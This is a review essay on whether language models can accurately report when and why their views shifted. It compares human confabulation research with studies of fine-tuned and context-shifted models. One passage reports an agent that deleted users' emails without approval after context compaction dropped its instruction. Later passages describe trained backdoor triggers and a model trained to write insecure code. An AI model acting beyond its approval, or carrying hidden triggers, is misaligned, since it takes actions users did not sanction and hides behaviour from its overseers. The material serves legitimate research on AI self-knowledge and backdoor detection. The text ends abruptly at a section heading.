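# Can language models accurately reconstruct when and why their own views shifted?

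## What would a true account of a changed view contain?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text available to it when it answers, including the conversation so far. A model may answer the same question differently the second time by chance, since most models choose their words partly at random, or because a disposition has changed. A disposition is a stable tendency to answer, choose or act in a certain way. A model's "view" can safely be taken to mean only a disposition to endorse a claim or a value, without assuming that the model experiences anything.

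Someone who notices that an assistant has come to agree with them may ask what persuaded it, and a company that has trained its model further may ask the new version what is different. The model will reply fluently, but its reply may not be true. People who explain their own changes of mind often confabulate, meaning that they make up a sincere-sounding explanation without access to the real cause, and models learned to explain themselves largely from text that people wrote. Judging a model's reply requires knowing what a correct one would contain.

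### Two routes to a changed view

Developers can change a model's views by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights through further training on a smaller set of examples. A view can also change while the weights stay the same, because of something the model has read or argued about in the conversation.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried both routes, fine-tuning and prompting, on the same beliefs. They gave each of ten open-weight models a belief about itself, such as being incapable or being lovable. They fine-tuned on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, all written from the standpoint of one belief, then tested the models on 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Before training, the models chose the reply matching a given belief a sixth of the time on average.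 Afterwards they chose it 14 to 24 percentage points more often, on kinds of question that the training examples had not covered. When the researchers instead wrote the belief into the prompt, the most effective prompts shifted the choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points. These ranges overlap so much that one probably could not tell from the answers alone which route had produced them.

In ordinary use, a model's beliefs can shift as text accumulates in its context, without anyone writing the new belief into the prompt. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as the difference between *p(y | x, ∅)* and *p(y | x, c)*, where *x* is a question, *y* the model's answer, *c* the accumulated text and ∅ an empty context. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference must come from *c*. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted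 by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model. This kind of change disappears in a fresh conversation, whereas a change in the weights persists. The beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained into models kept 44 to 88% of their original strength when the models were given a different role to play.

### What each route leaves behind

A model can check its earlier answers within a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of the AI company's developer documentation, the input at each turn holds all the previous conversation plus the new message. A model that changes its answer at turn thirty can therefore still read turns one to twenty-nine, including its earlier answer. However, according to the same page, the system strips out the private reasoning the model wrote before its earlier answers, so the working behind an old answer may be missing even though the answer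 remains.

More information is lost in long conversations, because a model can take in only so much text. Many systems handle this limit by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that does this automatically once a conversation nears a set length. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary does not reach the model again in that session.

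Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted standing instructions in long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. These were instructions, not opinions, so the 17% doesn't estimate how much of a change of mind would survive. In one test, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for the user's approval before deleting them. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. In those 28 sessions, the agent's behavior changed because the instruction was lost, and its context held no sign that the instruction had ever been there, so it could not have correctly explained why it started deleting emails. This loss is a design choice, though. *You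 don't need long context* (2026) proposes keeping every message in a log outside the context that the agent can search.

Training leaves no text at all in front of the model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, write the weights after fine-tuning as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and τᵢ for the difference that fine-tuning made. The difference is a very long list of numbers, with no dates in it and no sentences. A developer who kept both versions can subtract one from the other. The fine-tuned model, when it answers a question about itself, ordinarily runs on the sum alone. If it can tell what it used to think, it has to do so from whatever traces of θ₀ the sum still carries, or by guessing.

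### Five claims, each of which can fail

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, to make risky economic choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. If someone asked this model what it prefers, since when, and why, a complete reply might be, "I used to take the guaranteed sum. Since a round of fine-tuning I take the gamble, because the examples in that round did." This reply contains five separate claims.

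| Claim | In the risky-choice case | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A change occurred | "I choose differently now" | The same lottery questions, put many times to the model before and after fine-tuning |
| The new view | "I take the gamble" | The fine-tuned model's own choices |
| The old view | "I used to take the guaranteed sum" | The choices of a copy saved before fine-tuning |
| The date | "Since that round of fine-tuning" | Copies saved along the way |
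| The cause | "The examples took the gamble" | The training data, and a second run without those examples |

A model can report one of these correctly without being able to report the rest. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their model whether it preferred risk or safety, how it would rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and which way it thought they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries. They classed all its answers as self-aware, which is a perfect score on the new view, but they didn't ask about the old view or when it changed. The answers also don't show that the model could detect a change, since the researchers told it about the fine-tuning at the start of the lottery question.

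The old view is also easy to fake. A risk-seeking model that has just learned it was fine-tuned can reverse its present answer and say "I used to be cautious." This guess would often be right, but it would be wrong if the original model had been indifferent to risk or had already liked gambles. The only way to check is to look at the original model's answers.

Even the new view takes care to identify, because training does not always teach what developers intended. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. Scoring the predictions against the models' behaviour before fine-tuning made their self-knowledge look better than it was. Researchers can avoid this error by questioning the tuned model again and comparing its self-report with its current behaviour.

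Side effects of training cause the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety, and had another model grade their responses to harmful requests from 1 (least compliant) to 5. They measured the change in each category, such as violence, by subtracting the original model's average grade from the tuned model's. A customer-support model may refuse less often than it did before tuning, even though nothing in its training data concerned refusals. The statement "I was trained to handle customer queries" would then describe the training accurately but leave out the change in refusals.

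A model's stated beliefs and its actions can shift by different amounts and at different times. When Geng and colleagues had Claude-4-Sonnet debate, its stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% and its choices of action by 40.0%. When they used persuasion instead, the stated beliefs of the models they followed over time shifted early, while the actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. Such a change has no single date, so an account of when it happened would have to specify which part of the view it is dating and whether it is counting turns of a conversation or steps of training.

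### Causes, reasons and triggers

"Why" is the hardest part of the question to pin down, because a good reason for holding a view may not explain why the view changed. Asked why it takes the gamble, the risky-choice model might answer that a 50% chance of £300 is worth £150 on average, which is more than a certain £100. This is correct and a good reason to gamble, but it was equally true before fine-tuning, so it cannot explain the change if the model had chosen the certain £100 then.

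The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the reasons that favour an action from those that motivate the agent and those that explain what the agent did. In its example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but her motive is to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites obesity as her reason, she misstates her motive even though she justifies the tax well. A self-attribution, which is a self-report that names the cause of an answer or of a change, can be false in the same way and still sound reasonable.

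A second ambiguity is in what "cause" means. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone moves a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the triggering cause is the movement of the mouse, and the structuring causes are the hardware and programming that give the mouse that effect.

An unusually clear case comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model whose training data are public. Such models do better at mathematics when told to "think step by step". The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout one stage of the training data and trained the model on the result. When told to "Think duck duck goose", the model trained without this edit answered 6% of questions on a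 mathematics test correctly. The model trained on the edited data answered 17% correctly, about the same as the 15% it scored when told to "Think step by step". If that model worked through a problem at length and someone asked why, the answer "Because you told me to think duck duck goose" would correctly name the trigger but omit the training, without which the phrase would have had very little effect.

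Whether an account needs to identify a cause in the prompt or in the training data depends on how the view changed. If it changed during a conversation, the cause is somewhere in the text, perhaps an argument at turn twelve. For the risky-choice model, the wording of a lottery question triggers the current choice, but the fine-tuning examples caused the change. Researchers do not always test explanations of both. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states that it evaluates explanations of the effects of editing a prompt and leaves aside the training data that produced the behaviour.

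### Why models allow a stricter test

A psychologist who asks people why they changed their minds seldom knows the true answer, because nobody can question the person as they were last year or rerun a conversation with one remark deleted. With a language model, the experimenter can question a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training that will answer as it would have then, and can replay a conversation with one thing changed. The experimenter also chose the intervention, and so knows what it was and when it happened.

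In an everyday example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a piece of code, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers that one function could return. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. The repetition matters because a single replay might have come out differently by luck.

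This is a form of removal test, which checks whether the answer changes when the claimed cause is removed and everything else stays the same. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turn it into a scoring rule. They ask a question along with a user's suggested answer, then ask it four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer at first but gives it at most once in the four reruns, they count the suggestion as influential. If the model never adopted the suggestion, or gives the same answer in three or four of the reruns, they count it as not influential. They exclude cases with two out of four as inconclusive. The rule distinguishes answers that depend on the suggestion from answers that only agree with it, which a user cannot do from a single answer.

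Next comes the comparison with the model's own account. Take 100 answers that agree with a user's hint, and suppose the removal test shows that 40 of them depended on it. Asked what it relied on, the model credits the hint in 12 of those 40 and in 6 of the other 60. Its hit rate on real causes is 12/40, or 0.30. It correctly withholds credit in 54 of the 60 remaining cases, or 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

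(0.30 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.60

Ordinary accuracy would be higher, at 66 right out of 100. But a model that never credited the hint would get 60 out of 100 without telling the cases apart. On balanced accuracy that model scores 0.50, as does one that always credits the hint or one that guesses. A score of 0.60 is therefore only a little better than chance, and it falls within the range of 0.50 to 0.66 that Zhou and colleagues found for eleven leading models. Even a good score would not show how the model arrived at its account. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, treats accuracy as a separate requirement from privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not match.

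The removal test can miss some causes. If a hint merely strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, the test counts it as non-influential, whatever role it played inside the model. Testing a cause in training is harder, because it means training again without that cause. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also did this, replacing the word "okay" with "chicken" in the training data and keeping the starting checkpoint, training recipe, data order and random seed the same. Starting a response with "Chicken" then prompted the model to reason, as starting with "Okay" did in the original. "Okay" still worked when the researchers supplied it, even though they had removed it from that stage of the data, possibly because it had already helped before that stage began. A removal test on one round of training can miss a cause that mattered if an earlier round was enough to produce the same effect.

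## How well do people explain their own changes of mind?

Psychologists have no saved copies of people to question, but they can record what someone thinks before trying to change it. They can also put two groups in situations that differ in one detail and see whether that detail changes people's responses on average. Since around 1970, researchers have used both methods to check people's accounts of their earlier views and of what influenced them, and many of the accounts were wrong. Critics dispute how far these errors generalise, and whether they show that people have no access to the causes of their own judgements.

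### Remembering the old view

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. According to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the researchers brought the students back one or two weeks later in groups of three who agreed about busing. Each group also included a fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued persistently for the other side. After hearing the arguments, students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had favoured it turned against it.

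The researchers then asked all the students to recall their original opinions, reminding them that their answers would be checked against the originals. Control students remembered theirs accurately. Among the students who had taken part in the discussion, the original opponents remembered being much more favourable than they had been. The original supporters remembered being opposed, on average, and more opposed than the original opponents remembered being. No student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

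These students correctly reported only their new view. They didn't notice that it had changed, misremembered their old view and didn't recognize that the discussion had influenced them. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, since the control students remembered their views well. Saving face is also a poor explanation, because the students knew that the researchers could detect a false answer.

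Bem and McConnell (1970) had already found much the same with another method of persuasion. People who write an essay against their own opinion tend to shift towards the essay's position if they believe they freely chose to write it, but not if they write it under pressure or for a large payment. Bem and McConnell recorded participants' opinions, then asked them a week later, after the essay writers had finished, what they had originally thought. Control participants answered accurately. The essay writers' opinions had shifted substantially, but they said they had already held their new opinions a week earlier.

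Bem explains the shift itself with self-perception theory, the idea that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Someone who has just freely written against a policy concludes that they must oppose it. In the version that Greenwald (1975) discusses, people do this only when their internal evidence about what they think is weak or ambiguous. According to the main rival, cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their opinion without a good excuse, and they revise the opinion to relieve the discomfort.

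Dissonance theory predicts that reminding people of their original opinion will produce more change, because it sharpens the conflict. Self-perception theory predicts less change, because the reminder supplies the missing internal evidence. Greenwald did not think that tests of this kind could decide between the theories. *Dissonance and self perception* proposes that self-perception applies when people argue for a position they already find acceptable, and dissonance when they argue for one they would reject. The theories disagree about why the essay writers changed their opinions, but the writers misremembered their old opinions whichever theory is right.

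Ross (1989) proposed an explanation for these memory errors, which *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes as a two-step reconstruction. People start from what they think now, then apply an implicit theory, an unspoken assumption about whether that sort of opinion tends to last or change. A student in the busing experiment who assumed that their opinions were stable would remember their earlier opinion as matching their new one. The assumption of stability is reasonable. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. The assumption misleads people mainly when their opinions have changed. On Ross's account, people can also make the opposite error, since someone who assumes that they have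 changed a lot may remember their earlier views as more different from their present ones than they really were.

Wolfe and Williams tested recall after reading instead of after live persuasion. Early in the semester, students rated from 1 to 9 their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers picked 128 with firm answers, 72 who believed it and 56 who did not. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words about research on spanking, gave their current belief, and tried to recall their original rating. Those who read an article that contradicted their belief were more likely to change it, and students' recollections were biased towards their current beliefs. This bias did not depend on how well they had understood the article. Jarrett (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, concluded that people will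 tend to underestimate how much a convincing article has swayed them.

Picking only students with firm answers means that some of them will have answered more extremely than usual, and would have drifted back towards the middle without reading anything. The students who read an article they agreed with are an important comparison, since they should have drifted too.

Wolfe and Williams did not simply ask students whether they had changed their minds, because a person can answer that accurately only by remembering the earlier belief. In previous studies, people's impressions of how much they had changed did not consistently match their ratings before and after. Suppose a student's rating moves from 8 to 4, but the student recalls starting at 5 and so remembers a change of one point instead of four. The answer "yes, I changed my mind" would count as correct and hide most of the error.

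People can make this kind of error without anyone trying to persuade them. Learning how something turned out can change what they think they would have expected, an effect now known as hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description. Others were also told which outcome had occurred, and Fischhoff varied this so that each outcome was the "true" one for some of them. In one group of students, those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome had occurred always gave it a higher probability than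 those who were not told the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The instruction barely helped, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not known it. For one possible outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta, students who did not know the result gave a probability of 29.0%, and students trying to ignore it gave 41.5%. The war in Nepal was an exception, with little bias in this experiment.

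The outcome students read about also changed which facts seemed to matter. The description of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and at 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Students who were trying to ignore the outcome showed a similar pattern, so the reasons they reconstructed for their supposed earlier judgement also fit the outcome.

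These students were imagining a judgement they had never made. Fischhoff also describes a study of real memories that he did with Beyth. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. The estimates they remembered were higher than their original ones for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

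Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the experiment on ignoring a known outcome, the one most relevant to recovering an old view, with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate the original findings and concluded that the work has low replicability. The direction of the bias has reasonable support, at least in the experiment that Chen repeated, but the figure of 9 or 10 points is probably unreliable.

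### Naming the cause

People may not know what made them think what they now think. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence for this concerns the causes of a single choice or judgement, not of a change in a long-held view. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly.

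In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter (1966), participants took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. The researchers first gave some of them an inert pill and said it would cause palpitations and trembling, which shocks also cause. They expected these participants to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. These participants took four times as much current as the others. When an interviewer asked why they had taken more than average, a typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the researchers' hypothesis, participants typically said that many people probably would react that way, but that they themselves had not.

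The researchers could have been wrong about the reasoning that linked the pill to the shocks. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that something about the pill and its description must have made the difference, because that was what the experiment varied. The participants left it out of their explanations.

People also credit causes that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, some people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched in quiet. In a study of first impressions, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version liked the teacher less, and this made them find the same accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating. But they reported that the accent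 and mannerisms had made them like the teacher less.

Maier (1931) compared a hint that worked with one that did not. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution to find was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Maier first showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found helped no one. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

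Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by asking themselves, without noticing, whether a given cause would plausibly produce that kind of judgement, rather than by remembering how they reached it. They answer from causal theories shared across their culture. Weave and sheerness seem like good reasons for preferring a pair of stockings, while a place on a table does not. These theories are often correct in general, so they sometimes give the right answer in a particular case.

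If this is right, someone who was never in the situation should offer the same explanation as someone who was. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre, and judged how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she would be. The researchers varied five details between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. They measured each detail's true effect as the difference in average judgement between readers who were given it and readers who were not.

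The readers then said how each detail had influenced each of their judgements. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much more or less they would like someone if they knew the person was quite physically attractive. In the results below, a correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

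| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers and observers agreed closely on all four judgements, but the readers were right only about intelligence, where the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Guessing that superb academic credentials make an applicant seem intelligent takes no self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an explanation shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description. Li applies a similar standard, privileged access, to language models.

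Smith and Miller (1978) replied the following year. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they objected that the original argument used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and was framed so that no evidence could refute it. When they reanalysed the job applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them.

That experiment makes individual self-knowledge hard to detect. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure the effect of the spilled coffee on a group but not on any one reader. Suppose the coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly. An observer could match the average report without knowing how any particular reader had reacted, so the comparison would miss what each reader knew about herself.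 But this limitation does not explain the poor reports about liking, because even their averages bore no useful relation to the true effects.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the new data did not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects, and that the comparison with observers was confounded. Agreement between participants and observers proves little by itself. If a stranger hits someone in the street, the victim and anyone who hears about it will give the same reason for the victim's dislike of the stranger, but the victim may still know that reason in a way the others do not. Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that both groups relied on a shared theory, and the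 shared answers about liking, sympathy and flexibility were mostly wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. They said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the detail the researchers varied may have been only one of several influences on a response. In that case, participants could have been right that something else mattered more.

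*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stockings study have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might accurately describe how they compared the stockings without knowing that the right-hand position influenced their choice. This may well be a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to know why a view changed, because that is a question about causes.

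Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. They also expected accuracy to fall with time, as people forget what was in front of them and rely on stock explanations. Some of their best examples of accuracy came from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers can fit a statistical model to a series of a broker's judgements to estimate how much weight the broker gives to a company's earnings or growth potential, and then compare these weights with the ones the broker reports. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed such studies and found serious discrepancies, but almost all the studies also found some correspondence.

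Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were reciting rules from their training. To test this, they proposed asking brokers how much weight a neighbouring stockbroker would give each factor. The brokers' self-reports would add nothing if these answers predicted their own judgements equally well.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2023) found in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* that people can sometimes report their decision weights accurately. Together with the stockings study, this suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of cause. People may know how much they cared about a feature they were deliberately comparing without knowing that the order of the options affected them.

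### Explaining a view one never held

Choice-blindness experiments avoid some of the arguments about hidden causes by asking people to explain a choice they did not make. In the original 2005 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the researchers presented the other face as the participant's choice. According to Strandberg and colleagues, people often failed to notice and readily explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Those explanations could not have been accurate, because the participants had not chosen that face.

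Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral attitudes by reversing some of people's answers to a survey, and a 2013 study did the same with political attitudes. Participants in these studies accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. When researchers compared people's explanations of real choices with their explanations of swapped ones, they found no difference in meaning or emotional tone, so a listener would have had little basis for telling true explanations from invented ones.

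Strandberg and colleagues tested whether a planted view would last. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements, for instance that the Swedish state should take over responsibility for elementary schools from municipalities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of them across the midpoint of the scale, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed their answers, while the other half also explained their reasons. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, but they corrected only about half of the altered ones.

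Everyone rated the same issues again later in the session and about a week afterwards. Attitudes had shifted in both groups, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among the people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. There, people with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

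Giving reasons for a view therefore seems to have helped create it. This complicates any test of self-knowledge, because asking people to explain a view can change it. The effect may not hold for every kind of preference. Taya and colleagues (2014) found that false feedback changed people's preferences for faces in the short term but not a week later. Many of the participants who accepted an altered answer about school administration may also never have had much of an opinion on it.

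People who show choice blindness may still retain some trace of their original choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces but had an interviewer guide some participants in recalling how they had made their choice. The guided participants noticed most of the swaps. The guidance may have given them access to the process of choosing, as the researchers believe. Or it may only have strengthened their memory of the chosen face, which would be enough to catch a swap without any insight into why they had chosen it.

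### The pattern to look for in a model

People's errors about an old view mostly run towards the current one, so a test on a language model should record the direction of an error as well as its size. Let *O* be the model's original view, *C* its current view and *R* the view it says it used to hold, all measured on the same scale. The ratio

(*R* − *O*) / (*C* − *O*)

is 0 if the model recovers its old view exactly, and 1 if it presents its current view as the old one. Suppose a model took the gamble in 30% of lottery questions before fine-tuning and takes it in 90% now. If it says that it used to gamble 80% of the time, the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, and the model has made the same kind of error as the students in the busing experiment. If it says 10%, the ratio is −0.33, and the model has exaggerated the change, as it might if it were only guessing from the news of its fine-tuning.

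The test also needs models whose views have stayed the same. A model that always claims to have been consistent will be right in all of those cases, just as people who assume their opinions are stable are right when nothing has changed them. A model that wrongly claims consistency, as people tend to, may not do so for the same reasons. It could have learned from its training text that people tend to describe their opinions as long-standing.

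For claims about causes, the experiment with the job applicant suggests scoring plausible and implausible causes separately, and comparing the model's account with that of an observer who has only a description of the situation, which could be a second model that never went through the change. If the first model does better than the observer only on causes that anyone would guess, something is wrong with the comparison, because the observer should do equally well on those. The informative cases are those where the real cause looks unlikely. Adding a decoy, like Maier's useless hint, makes the test harder, because a model that goes by plausibility should choose the decoy whenever it looks more convincing than the real cause.

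Researchers can plant a false history to test whether a model will defend a view it never held. A separate 2026 study by Wu tried this method on human annotators and model judges. If explaining a view can shift it, as it did for the Swedish participants, researchers have to measure the view before asking for the explanation. They can put each question to a fresh copy of a model, whereas people carry the effects of each question into the next.

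## Can a fine-tuned model describe its new dispositions?

The students in the busing experiment at least knew their current views. It is less obvious how a fine-tuned model could know its own, because the examples that changed it are no longer in its context. If researchers also kept every description of the new disposition out of those examples, the model has to report something it never saw described. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, call the ability to do this behavioural self-awareness. They class it as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model states a conclusion that its training data imply but do not contain, with no examples in its context and no written-out reasoning.

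### Examples that never name the disposition

Betley and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 500 questions that each offered two options, such as a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. They discarded unsuitable questions and removed words such as "risk", "safe" and "chance". They then made two datasets from the same questions. In one, the answer was always the letter of the riskier option, and in the other it was always the letter of the safer option. They fine-tuned GPT-4o five times on each dataset.

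When the researchers asked each model for one word describing its risk-related behaviour, the risk-seeking version answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse version always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave a mixture, led by "balanced" at 34% and "cautious" at 29%. The reversed dataset is a good control because both versions were trained on the same lotteries, so exposure to gambling alone would not explain why they described themselves in opposite ways.

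The researchers also tested the models without asking them to describe themselves. They told each model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked something unrelated, such as why cats purr. The risk-seeking models were more likely than the risk-averse ones to answer in German. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed the same difference between its risk-seeking and risk-averse versions on six of the seven kinds of question.

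One of those questions told the model that the researchers had fine-tuned it to have a certain attitude when choosing between two options, and asked it to name that attitude in one word. The risk-seeking models answered "bold" 52% of the time and "decisive" 39%. But the original GPT-4o, which hadn't had this training, answered "decisive" 56% of the time. It answered as if the false premise were true, although the one-word limit left it little room to object. As with Bozoukov and colleagues' lottery question, a correct answer doesn't show that the model noticed a change.

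The self-reports also partly reflected how risk-seeking the models were. The researchers varied how strongly each round of training adjusted the weights, which produced models that gambled more or less often. They then compared the models' self-rated appetite for risk with their choices between random lotteries. Among models trained on the same dataset, the correlation was 0.45 for one dataset and 0.67 for the other. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 0.03 to 0.74.

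More worryingly, the risk-seeking models also tended to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, though less strongly than themselves. Perhaps the training had only made words like "bold" more likely whenever risk came up. To check, the researchers added examples in which six other people made the choices that the original GPT-4o expected of them. The tendency to describe Lucy as risk-seeking almost disappeared, as it did for other people the new examples had never mentioned, but the models still described themselves as risk-seeking. This suggests that a model can learn that a disposition is its own, but it may need examples of other people who lack it.

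Betley and colleagues then tested a disposition that is harder to spot. They trained GPT-4o on conversations from a game in which one player secretly steers the other into saying a word, such as "bark", without saying it first. The word never appeared in the training data. Given a list of 100 words and asked which one they had been trained to make the user say, the models picked the right word with accuracy above 0.9.

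### Knowing that there is a trigger

The researchers also used the game to build a harmless version of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. In these conversations, the user mentioned a made-up six-digit region code. If the code began with 392, the model steered towards "bark", and if it began with 718, towards "ring". The researchers trained control models on the same kind of data, but with no connection between the code and the word.

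The researchers asked each model whether its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. On average, the models with a backdoor gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the control models gave it 0.75. The difference is real, but the control models were wrong most of the time. If each model answered according to these probabilities, the hit rate would be 0.95 and the correct-rejection rate 0.25, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. A stricter threshold, such as counting only probabilities above 0.85 as a yes, might separate the two groups much better. But choosing the threshold requires control models, which someone who has downloaded a suspicious model won't have.

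None of the models could name the trigger when the researchers asked which code would make a model aim for "bark". The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. These models had learned to go from a code to a word, and the question required the reverse. Such a model could truthfully say that it behaves differently in some conversations without being able to say which ones.

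In an updated version of the study, Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write code with security flaws. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model could state, "The code I write is insecure." This describes what the training examples had in common, but doesn't show whether the model could also describe the training's considerable effects outside programming.

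These effects require little training. Betley and colleagues found that a single pass through 32 examples of risky choices was enough to change both GPT-4o's choices and how it described itself. Bozoukov and colleagues later produced the same ability in smaller models by training a single very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model.

### Reporting numbers that are hard to guess

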